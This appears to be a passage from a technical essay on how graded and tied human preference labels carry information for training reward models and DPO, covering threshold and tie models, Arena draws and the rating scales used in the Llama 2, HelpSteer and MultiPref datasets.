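A developer can also discard information by keeping only the order of ratings. If a rater gives one response 5 out of 5 and another 2, converting the scores to "chosen" and "rejected" removes how far apart the scores were and how high each one was. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves, for a statistical model of several ratings by the same person, that this conversion loses Fisher information about every combination of the model's parameters, even if all the ties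 are kept.

Developers who have only binary labels can instead choose better pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select comparisons for labeling, favoring varied pairs whose outcome is not obvious. When the gap between two responses is very large, comparing each with an intermediate response can help, because reward differences add up. If A is 6 points ahead of C and B is halfway between them, using half the votes to compare A with B and half to compare B with C provides 4.6 times as much information about the full gap as using them all to compare A with C. At a gap of 3, splitting the votes provides less information than comparing A with C directly, since each half of the gap gets only half the votes and the errors of the two estimates add up.

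Selecting pairs that split the vote can still produce labels that carry little information. Xing shows that the information in a binary label about Δ is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. A close split brings p(1 − p) near its maximum, but if the split is close because raters can't see the difference, β is small and so is the information. At an even split with β = 0.1, a developer would need 100 labels to learn as much as from one label from an attentive rater (β = 1).

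### What if raters use the scale differently?

The worked case assumes that the thresholds are known and that all raters share them. The first assumption matters less, because Iannario and colleagues had to estimate the thresholds from the same data and still gained from finer categories. The assumption that raters share thresholds is stronger. Suppose one rater says "much better" whenever a judgment exceeds 1, while the model places that threshold at 3. On a pair with Δ = 1, the rater gives this answer half the time, a rate the model predicts only at Δ = 3.

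People do differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some experts making aesthetic judgments never declared a tie between two items, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. When the experts scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Binary labels are less exposed to this problem because they have only one threshold, and zero is a natural place for it. However, a rater who favors whichever response comes first would still shift that threshold.

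The calculation also assumes that the grade and the choice come from the same judgment. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, analyze a model without this assumption. The true difference between two items affects which one a person prefers, but given that preference, the size of the grade is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for every pair. They prove that, with enough comparisons, a developer who ranks items by adding up the grades gets a more accurate ranking by first converting the grades to binary choices.

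Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, and every rater grades the strength of their preference as 1 or 3 with equal probability, whichever response they prefer. The grades contribute only noise, so adding them up requires about 26% more raters than counting the choices to be equally sure that A is ahead. An analyst who knew this could ignore the grades and do exactly as well as with binary labels. Counting choices does better here because adding up the grades uses them badly, not because binary labels contain more information.

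Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's scores for AI responses, where large differences are rarer than small ones. This doesn't show that the size of a grade is unrelated to the true difference, because strong grades are also rare on close pairs in the threshold model. There, they make up about 9% of grades when Δ = 0 but 50% when Δ = 3. Telling the two models apart requires checking whether pairs with more lopsided votes also receive stronger grades.

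### Labels that are right on average

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose another theory of graded labels, one without thresholds. They score each label from 0 to 1, with 1 for a win for A, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss and values in between for intermediate grades. Their central assumption is that these labels are unbiased, meaning that the average over raters equals the true probability that people prefer A. They defend this assumption with the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that individual errors tend to cancel out in an average.

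Their example is a pair for which the true probability is 0.8. With binary labels, 80% of raters answer 1 and 20% answer 0, so the variance around the true value is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

With a tie option, 60% of raters could choose A and 40% could declare a tie. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to

0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.06

The binary labels are in effect the three-answer labels with extra noise. If every rater who would have declared a tie flips a coin instead, half of the 40% land on A, and the result is the original 80–20 split. Averaging several binary labels also reduces this noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an average of m independent binary labels as p(1 − p)/m, so it takes about 2.7 of them to match one label with a tie option. Adding a "slightly better" answer worth 0.75 could reduce the variance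 to 0.01, equivalent to averaging 16 binary labels, but only if 80% of raters answered "A is slightly better" and the other 20% answered that A is clearly better.

These reductions in variance are best cases, and unbiasedness alone doesn't guarantee them. If 70% of raters chose A, 20% declared a tie and 10% chose B, the average would still be 0.8, but the variance would be 0.11. In the original example, one rater in five chooses B when ties aren't allowed, but nobody does when they are. That is plausible if those raters are nearly indifferent, but not if they have different tastes and really prefer B.

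Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random coin-flip labels. A family that can fit coin flips easily can also fit the accidents of a particular dataset, so when the complexity is high, good results on the training data are weaker evidence of good results on new data. Finer labels contain less random noise to fit, which lowers the limit on how far results on training data and new data can differ. This limit describes the worst case, so lowering it doesn't by itself mean that a particular reward model will be more accurate.

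They therefore ran two experiments. In the first, they trained reward models on labels at four levels of granularity, the coarsest being binary. Finer labels produced reward models that performed better, both on test data similar to the training data and on data from other sources. In the second, they varied the share of tied pairs in the training data. Including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model, which is some evidence against the common practice of discarding them.

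However, the preference probabilities for these pairs came from a reward model with 27 billion parameters, not from people. The researchers generated the labels from those probabilities, so the labels were unbiased by construction. The experiments support the claim that unbiased graded labels are better for training, but they can't show whether people produce such labels.

### Would real raters be unbiased?

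If developers draw raters at random from a population, binary labels give an unbiased estimate of the share of people in it who would choose A, because each rater only has to report a choice. Graded labels are unbiased only if raters also use the intermediate answers at the right rates. Nothing in the task ensures that they will, so there is reason to expect bias.

When raters follow the threshold model and a tie counts as 0.5, the average label generally won't match the share of raters who would choose A if they had to decide. If 80% would choose A, thresholds at ±0.69 lead to 67% choosing A, 22% declaring a tie and 11% choosing B. The average label is 0.78, which is close. But if raters declare a tie unless their judgment is beyond ±2, 35% choose A, 62% declare a tie and 3% choose B. The average drops to 0.66, and a reward model trained on these labels would underestimate A's lead.

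Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could define "slightly better" in the instructions to raters to mean that 75% of people would agree. This gives the number 0.75 a clear meaning, but raters would then be predicting how other people would vote instead of reporting how much better they find a response. That prediction is harder to make and measures something different.

The two questions can have very different answers, as with the typo. If 99% of people would choose the corrected version, the guideline requires a grade close to 1, and a rater who answers "slightly better" is wrong. A target of 0.75 would give a fitted reward difference of 1.1, compared with 4.6 for 0.99. The mistaken label estimates the vote less accurately, but a developer who wants to know how much the typo matters might well prefer it.

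On a divisive question, the label instead understates how strongly people feel. Suppose three quarters of people strongly prefer a blunt answer and the rest strongly prefer a gentle one. Under the guideline, every rater should report that the blunt answer is slightly better, even though nobody holds that view.

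## What does a tie mean, and how can a model learn from it?

The threshold model behind the three-answer label treats every tie as evidence that two responses are close in quality. This is correct for Chloe, who found the two answers about interest-rate swaps equally good, but not for Dev, who might click the same button because he can't judge them. A developer who trains on ties therefore has to know, or assume, why raters chose them.

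### Five reasons for a tie

Some pairs of replies are equally good, or so close that nobody would notice the difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from Anthropic's data. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user wants to do, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. One reply is labeled as better in the dataset, but ten reward models trained on the same data scored them only 0.003 points apart on average.

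Other ties, like Dev's, don't mean the two answers are close in quality. A rater may see two answers that both invent a tax deduction and not care which is worse. Another may compare a blunt, complete account of a medical prognosis with a gentler one that leaves things out, understand both fully, and find that neither is better but that they aren't equal either.

| Reason for the tie | Is the reward difference near zero? | What could tell the developer more |
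|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Yes | Nothing more is needed |
| Difference too small to notice | Nearly | More votes, or a closer look |
| Inability to judge | Unknown | A rater who knows the subject |
| Both responses bad | Often, but not always | A separate rating of each response |
| Responses that resist comparison | There may be no single difference | Separate ratings for accuracy, tone and so on |

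Training a reward model on comparisons only affects the difference between two scores, so a tie between two terrible answers has the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones. Arena has offered separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but the distinction is useful for training only if the loss function can lower both scores.

### When small differences add up

If a tie meant exact equality, then whenever A tied with B and B tied with C, A would equal C. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce showed why this fails in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between those two amounts is a series of 401 cups, including the first and last, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, so they are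 indifferent in all 400 comparisons, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

Luce called this kind of preference ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, every option has a value, and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and ten drafts of an answer each contain one more needless sentence than the last, which lowers the draft's value by 0.2. Raters will call every neighboring pair a tie, but they will prefer the first draft to the tenth because its value is 1.8 higher. A reward model could fit these judgments if it only had to keep the scores of tied responses within the threshold of each other, but not if it had to make them equal.

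Philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, have tested whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. If the blunt and the gentle prognosis are equally good, fixing a clumsy paragraph in the blunt one should make it better than the gentle one. If the rater prefers the repaired version to the original but still can't choose between the repaired version and the gentle one, the original two prognoses were not exactly equal.

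That doesn't yet show that the two answers are incomparable, because a semiorder can produce the same judgments. Suppose the rater notices only differences in value greater than 1, and the blunt answer is worth 0, the gentle one 0.8 and the repaired blunt one 1.2. The rater notices that the repair improved the blunt answer, but the repaired answer still ties with the gentle one because it leads by only 0.4.

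Improving both answers closes this gap. If the rater notices each improvement, each is worth more than the threshold. The rater then compares the improved blunt answer with the original gentle one, and the improved gentle answer with the original blunt one. When the improved answers' leads in these two comparisons are added, the original values cancel, leaving the combined value of the two improvements. That total is more than two thresholds, so at least one lead must be more than one threshold, and the rater should prefer that improved answer. If both comparisons still end in ties, no scale with a fixed threshold can explain them.

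Dev might also fail this test, since he could notice better wording in both answers without knowing which one describes swaps correctly. His ties should disappear once he learns the subject, but learning more wouldn't necessarily help someone choose between candor and comfort. The test adds four comparisons to the original, and more if judgments are noisy, so it is better suited to auditing a sample than to routine labeling.

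### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians have two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. Both are easiest to write using the strength λ of a response, which is e raised to the power of its reward. In this notation, the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred to B is λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)).

Rao and Kupper published the first in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that some judges' perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference, and so they added a threshold of perception, α. As in the information calculation, a rater chooses A only if a noisy impression of the difference is above the threshold, which has probability σ(Δ − α). With ν = e^α, this gives

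P(A wins) = λ(A) / (λ(A) + νλ(B))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ(A)λ(B) / [(λ(A) + νλ(B))(λ(B) + νλ(A))]

The three-answer label had ν = 2. Setting ν = 1 removes the threshold and leaves the Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at λ(A)/λ(B), as in the Bradley-Terry model, even when ties are possible. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, by which the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. The win probabilities must then be cλ(A) and cλ(B) for some number c. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the square root of their product, which is c√(λ(A)λ(B)). Since the three probabilities must add up to one,

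P(A wins) = λ(A) / [λ(A) + λ(B) + δ√(λ(A)λ(B))]

P(tie) = δ√(λ(A)λ(B)) / [λ(A) + λ(B) + δ√(λ(A)λ(B))]

The parameter δ controls how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ).

With ν = 3 and δ = 2, both models predict that equally strong responses tie half the time. If A is four times as strong as B (Δ = 1.39), Rao and Kupper's formula gives A a 4/(4 + 3) = 57% chance of winning. Davidson's model gives weights of 4 to a win for A, 1 to a win for B and 2√4 = 4 to a tie, so A's chance of winning is 4/9 = 44%.

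| Strengths of A and B | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | Rao-Kupper | 57.1% | 35.2% | 7.7% |
| 4 to 1 | Davidson | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 100 to 1 | Rao-Kupper | 97.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 to 1 | Davidson | 82.6% | 16.5% | 0.8% |

The two models differ on which raters choose a tie when a tie button is added. Without the button, 80% of raters would choose A in the 4-to-1 pair. In Davidson's model, A still gets 80% of the non-tie votes, because the same proportion of each side's voters switch to a tie. In Rao and Kupper's model, A's share rises to 88%, because raters whose impressions fall below a threshold choose a tie, and most of B's votes came from weak impressions. A developer could find out which model fits better by offering the button to a random half of raters and comparing A's share of the non-tie votes in the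 two halves.

They also differ on very unequal pairs. Davidson's model still predicts ties in one in six comparisons when A is a hundred times as strong as B. That seems too many for attentive raters who know the subject, but perhaps not for a group that includes people like Dev.

A developer who only wants a ranking needs neither formula. In Davidson's model, as Firth and colleagues explain, the strengths depend only on how many times each item won plus half the number of times it tied. If every item meets every other equally often, ranking the items by points, with two for a win and one for a tie, gives the same order as fitting the model. This supports the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which put half the weight on each clip in a tie.

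Splitting ties does, however, shrink the reward differences. In the 4-to-1 pair, splitting Davidson's ties gives A two thirds of the votes, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward difference of 0.69, half the true value. When δ is 2, splitting ties halves every difference, so only the unit changes. For other values of δ, the proportional reduction depends on the size of the difference.

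Davidson's model has also done worse than simpler methods in practice. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, ranked 16 classification algorithms by their accuracy on up to 132 datasets, and called a result a tie when the difference in accuracy was small relative to the variation between test runs. Counting a tie as a win for both algorithms, counting it as half a win for each, and ignoring it all worked about equally well, while Davidson's model did much worse. In the largest comparison, ranges that should have contained 90% of the observed results contained 38% under Davidson's model and 92% when a tie counted as half a win for each algorithm.

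This is weak evidence against using the model for human judgments, because the ties came from a rule applied to accuracy scores, not from raters. Wainer may also have set the model up incorrectly. The paper labels the formula for A's overall chance of winning as the chance that A wins if there is no tie. For two equal algorithms that tie a third of the time, that formula gives 1/3, but the chance of winning if there is no tie is 1/2. If the software used the formula as labeled, a poor fit would be unsurprising.

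### What happens without a tie button?

Forcing a choice can recover information that a tie would hide. In the 1880s, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on a finger and had to say which was greater, even when they had no confidence in the answer. They were still right more often than chance, so they could detect differences that they would otherwise have reported as ties.

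Even when people are offered a "no preference" option, those who are indifferent may not use it. Sensory scientists sometimes give consumers two identical samples of a food, and many still state a preference. Product testers can use these results as a baseline for judging results from different samples. A developer could similarly show raters two trivially different responses from time to time, in random order, and count how many choose a tie.

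Presser and Schuman reported in 1980 that explicitly offering a middle option in survey questions usually moved 10 to 20% of respondents into it, and mostly left the ratio of "for" to "against" unchanged. Davidson's model has the same pattern, but the survey questions were about political and social attitudes, and comparing two texts may be different.

If raters must choose, the effect on the reward depends on what they do with pairs they would have called ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that they pick at random, and that their other judgments follow Rao and Kupper's model. They prove that a developer who fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to an unlimited supply of such labels will find a difference of

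Δ(fitted) = Δ + log [ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ)) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the fitted difference is too small. With ν = 3, the 4-to-1 pair has a true difference of 1.39 and a fitted one of 1.08. Very small differences shrink by a quarter, while large ones shrink by at most 0.51 points. Forcing guesses therefore reduces the fitted difference by a larger proportion for weak preferences than for strong ones.

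The effect of forcing a choice depends mainly on whether raters guess at random. In Rao and Kupper's derivation, a rater who declares a tie has a faint impression of the difference. If raters follow that impression when they must choose, 65% of the would-be ties in the 4-to-1 pair go to A, and the binary labels give the correct difference of 1.39. Peirce and Jastrow's result suggests that people can do this when a difference is real but barely perceptible. Following an impression is less likely to help someone who can't judge the responses at all. Dev's forced choice is probably random or, worse, a vote for whichever answer is longer.

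There is therefore a reasonable case for leaving out the tie button when raters know the subject and the options in each pair are close. Raters who can't judge a pair need a different button, like the one Christiano and colleagues provided for clips that raters couldn't compare.

### Training a model to leave ties alone

Ordinary DPO has no place for a tie, and developers have usually dropped close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the makers of Meta's Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses, and set out to use such pairs instead. They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models. As before, Δ is the reward difference that DPO calculates from the language model's own probabilities. With Rao and Kupper's formula the losses are

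loss for a win = −log σ(Δ − α)

loss for a tie = −log σ(Δ − α) − log σ(−Δ − α) − log(ν² − 1)

and with Davidson's they are

loss for a win = log(1 + e^(−Δ) + δe^(−Δ/2))

loss for a tie = loss for a win + Δ/2 − log δ

In both versions, the loss for a tie is lowest when Δ is zero. The first loss is the DPO loss with a margin, α, subtracted from the difference, so the winner needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. This makes sense because choosing A is stronger evidence for A when the rater could have declared a tie.

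The next table shows how much a single label pushes Δ, using the same ν and δ as before. A positive number moves the two responses further apart, and a negative one moves them closer together.

| Loss | Push when Δ = 0 | Push when Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, "A wins" | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Rao-Kupper, "A wins" | +0.75 | +0.29 |
| Rao-Kupper, tie | 0 | −0.67 |
| Davidson, "A wins" | +0.50 | +0.27 |
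| Davidson, tie | 0 | −0.23 |

If ordinary DPO trains on a tied pair with an arbitrary winner, it pushes the scores of the two responses apart even when the model already scores them equally. The tie losses update the model only when the scores differ, and the update brings them closer together.

The table also shows how a mistaken tie affects training. Suppose A is better by 2 points and the model has learned this. Under Rao and Kupper's loss, one tie from a rater like Dev then pulls the difference down more than twice as hard as one informed vote for A pushes it up. Under Davidson's loss, the tie's pull is slightly weaker than the vote's push, so a developer who can't separate indifference from ignorance has some reason to prefer Davidson's.

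Chen and colleagues tested both losses on translation and summarization, using ties they constructed rather than ties labeled by people. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each source sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. For summarization, they first ran ordinary DPO on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

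Adding the ties to ordinary DPO's training data made it perform worse on all the tasks, at almost every level of drift from the starting model. The tie-aware versions trained with the ties had about the same best scores as ordinary DPO trained without them, but they stayed closer to the starting model.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If people prefer A half the time, the best solution keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's the same as in the starting model. Ties therefore train the model to preserve that ratio, and without them ordinary DPO learns preferences that people don't have. Chen and colleagues measured this on new translation pairs. After training on clear pairs alone, with the weakest of three penalties for drifting from the starting model, the reward differences for tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, while those for clear pairs averaged 8.2. The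 model was often extremely confident, in either direction, about pairs that were ties by construction. With Rao and Kupper's loss and ties in the training data, the standard deviation for tied pairs fell to 1.3.

The same models could also sort new pairs into wins and ties. Under Rao and Kupper's rule, the model trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The tie-aware model correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

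These results show that the losses work when a tie means that two responses are close in quality. Human raters' ties have a mixture of causes, and how the losses would perform on them remains untested here. BLEURT both defined the translation ties and graded the final translations, so the definition of a tie matched the goal of training unusually well.

### Later tests

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to learning from human ties. It used a version of DPO based on Rao and Kupper's model, with a lower threshold at which equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. Most of the experiments defined a tie as two responses with the same score from GPT-4, but one used votes by visitors to Arena. The experiments measured how often the trained model preferred the winning response in test pairs.

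| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Tie-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 scores, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Arena votes, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Arena votes, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Ties from human votes hurt ordinary DPO and helped the tie-aware version, as the theory predicts, but ties from GPT-4's scores hurt both. Most of these changes are only one or two points, and a single comparison on human data can't settle the question.

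On six general benchmarks, much of the advantage of Guo and colleagues' method had little to do with ties. Mistral-7B trained with their method on data without ties averaged 71.0%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO. The method's threshold also acts as a margin on clear pairs, which may explain this improvement. Adding 20% ties to their method's training data raised the average only to 71.2%, and 30% lowered it to 67.4%. Ordinary DPO improved to 70.8% when a fifth of its pairs were ties with arbitrary winners. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ties always harm DPO, and suggests that 66.2% was an unusually poor result.

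Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models to mark the ties among more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's data. Llama marked 847 and Qwen marked 3,553. When the researchers trained on mixtures with more of these ties, the tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often. The fourfold difference between the two judges matters more for data collection, because it means "equally good" has no fixed meaning until someone sets a threshold.

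More recent work uses the formulas outside DPO. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses both tie models to rank chatbots. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Rao and Kupper's in reinforcement learning for moral argument, where a model's responses compete in a tournament that often produces draws. The fitted strengths serve as the reward, and the method pulls them all toward a neutral baseline because an undefeated response would otherwise have infinite strength.

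### Are draws between chatbots a sign of equal ability?

The largest collections of human ties come from Arena, where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three Arena datasets, with 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were ties.

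Rating systems usually treat a draw as half a win for each side. In Elo, best known from chess, a model that had a 75% chance of winning loses points if it draws, and its opponent gains them. Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted every result, including draws.

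Ignoring draws improved the predictions of all four rating systems, with average relative gains of 0.5 to 3.0%. These gains were small, and accuracy was low to begin with. For search systems, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0%. But the gains appeared in nearly every combination of rating system and dataset, and leaving out the same number of battles at random had almost no effect. Predictions of the draws themselves also improved.

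To find out why draws happen, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will probably give the same answer. The competing models' ratings hardly predicted draws. Draws were less common only in the 10% of battles with the widest rating gaps, and by just 4 to 11%.

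Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly don't indicate that two models are equally able. That is a fair conclusion about models, but a draw can still mean that the two answers were equally good. A reward model scores answers, so a draw on a question about the capital of France is correct training data for it, even though the same draw is misleading on a leaderboard.

The weak link between ties and ratings is also roughly what Davidson's model predicts, unless the rating gaps are very large. If equally able chatbots draw 35% of their battles, then under this model a chatbot that wins three quarters of its decided battles against some opponent would still draw 32% of its battles with that opponent.

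Davidson's model can also explain the gain from ignoring draws. In that model, decided battles follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they give the right ratings on their own. Counting draws as half wins in the same example would lower the stronger chatbot's score from 75% to 67% and put the ratings too close together. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the half-win rule than against learning from draws. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that Bradley-Terry rankings need more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent, which is another drawback of the half-win rule.

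The standard formulas don't allow ties to be more common on some questions than on others. They use a single δ or ν for the whole dataset, so a tie on an easy question counts as much as a tie on a hard one, where good and bad models usually differ. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) instead gives every pair of competing systems its own threshold. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, face a similar problem with a language model that compares texts and names the features on which they differ. When the model doesn't mention a feature, they treat that as a sign that the texts are similar in that respect, but they give it less weight if the model rarely mentions that feature in general. Estimating a separate tie rate for each type of question would similarly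 give less weight to Arena ties where ties are common, though it wouldn't distinguish a visitor who found two answers equally good from one who had no idea which was right.

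## What do raters do when given a graded scale?

The amount of information calculated for graded labels depends on raters using the grades consistently. Developers have collected grades since at least 2020, and although many discarded them before training, there is a fair amount of evidence on how raters use them.

### What the forms ask

After OpenAI used a 9-point confidence scale for summaries and Anthropic used an 8-point scale for chat replies, Meta collected a much larger set of graded comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a rater wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked the chosen one as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The weakest grade covers both indifference and ignorance, so Chloe and Dev would both have used it. When Meta compared its finished models with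 competitors, it used a different scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Nvidia has released two graded datasets. In the first, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters judged each pair independently. They could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or mark neither as valid, and they wrote a short reason for their choice. The researchers left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. The second, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used the same form and is more than four times as large. Its more than 6,400 raters included people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code.

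MultiPref (2024) has a tie option. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair and marked any preference as clear or slight. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), they also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. A narrower dataset in *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025) uses a similar five-option scale for slide decks, with separate grades for content, coherence and design.

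| Dataset | Answers offered | Raters per pair | Released | Used in the developers' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 (177,000 pairs) | 9-point confidence scale | Usually one | Choice and confidence | Winner only |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness, 2022 (166,000 pairs) | 8 points, no tie | One | Chosen and rejected texts | Winner only, without the weakest grade |
| Llama 2, 2023 (1.4 million pairs) | A choice and four grades | — | Statistics only | Winner and grade |
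| Llama 3, 2024 | A choice and a grade | — | Statistics only | Stronger preferences only |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 (9,125 pairs) | Three grades each way, or "neither valid" | 3–5 | Merged grade and reasons | Pairs with a merged winner |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (40,476 pairs) | Same | 3–5 | Merged grade and reasons | Pairs with a merged winner |
| MultiPref, 2024 (10,461 pairs) | Clear or slight each way, or a tie | 4 | Individual ratings | Depends on the study |

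These datasets are still in use. The reward model in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, about half of them from HelpSteer3-Preference.

### How often do raters choose each grade?

Weak preferences are common on every form for which figures exist. Wang and colleagues report enough about HelpSteer2-Preference to work out most of the distribution of its grades, which are merged from several raters.

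| Merged grade | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Response 1 better or much better | 21.7% |
| Response 1 slightly better | 14.8% |
| No overall preference | 21.9% |
| Response 2 slightly better | 18.5% |
| Response 2 better or much better | 23.1% |

More than half of the pairs ended with a slight preference or none. Response 2 won more often than Response 1, and most of its lead came from the "slightly better" grades. Raters who see little difference may lean toward the answer they read last, which could explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

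After Kaufmann and colleagues removed the longest texts from MultiPref, 26% of the individual ratings were ties, close to the 29.4% that Guo and colleagues counted in a public set of Arena conversations. Slight preferences on MultiPref also outnumbered clear ones, but by at most about two to one, because a third of the comparisons had no partner when Kaufmann and colleagues tried to match each slight preference with a clear one from the same rater. Ties and slight preferences therefore made up between 63% and 75% of all ratings.

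The distribution of grades also changes as models improve. Meta collected its data in 14 weekly batches and sampled responses from newer versions of its model as they became available. The share of "negligibly better/unsure" grades rose sharply over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" grades fell. Meta's researchers attribute this to the better model, because choosing between two good responses is harder than choosing between two mediocre ones. If they are right, binary labels lose more information as models improve, because more of the labels come from raters who could barely choose. A rule that keeps only strong preferences would also discard a growing share of the data.

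### The same words, used differently

Raters on different projects can use the same scale very differently. In three of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, the merged grades have two peaks, one near "better" for each response. In the multilingual part they have one peak, near zero, as do the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two companies that supplied the raters trained them differently, or because some prompts were easier and so produced responses of more similar quality.

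| Data | Company that supplied the raters | Source of prompts | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mainly ShareGPT | One, near zero |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Two, near "better" |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two, near "better" |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One, near zero |

Neither explanation fits all four rows on its own. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades have a single peak. ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, supplied both the code and multilingual prompts, but the code grades have two peaks. Scale AI may have changed how it trained raters between the two projects, or code may produce larger differences in quality, since a program often either works or doesn't.

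If raters on one project say "better" where raters on another would say "slightly better", a model trained on the combined data will learn this difference in how raters use the scale as if it were a difference in response quality. Binary labels would mostly avoid this problem.

### How several grades become one

Nvidia's researchers convert the grades to numbers, from −3 for "Response 1 is much better" to 3 for "Response 2 is much better", with no zero. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference they then:

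1. keep the three grades that are closest together, to limit the influence of outliers;
2. discard the pair if those three grades span more than two points, which removes 10% of pairs;
3. average the three grades and round to the nearest whole number;
4. leave the pair out of training if the result is 0, which removes 22% of the remaining pairs.

About 70% of the original pairs remain, leaving 7,118 for training and validation. In the researchers' example, a pair with grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fails at the second step because its three closest grades run from −1 to 3.

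Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the two answers about interest-rate swaps on this form, with A as Response 1. Dev skips the task, as some of Nvidia's raters did when they couldn't judge a pair. Ana gives −3 and Ben gives −1. Chloe sees no difference but must choose, so she clicks "slightly better" for one of the answers at random. If she picks A, the average is −1.67, which rounds to −2, and the dataset lists A as "better", although none of the three gave that grade. If she picks B, the grades span four points, so the pair is left out of the dataset.

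Together, the filters remove every pair whose three closest grades disagree about the winner and keep every pair whose three closest grades agree. Two grades that favor the same response are never more than two points apart, so a wider span always means that raters disagreed about the winner. If they disagreed and the span is only two points, every grade must be 1 or −1, and the average of three such grades rounds to 0. A merged grade of 0 therefore always comes from raters who slightly preferred different responses, never from a shared judgment that the two are equal.

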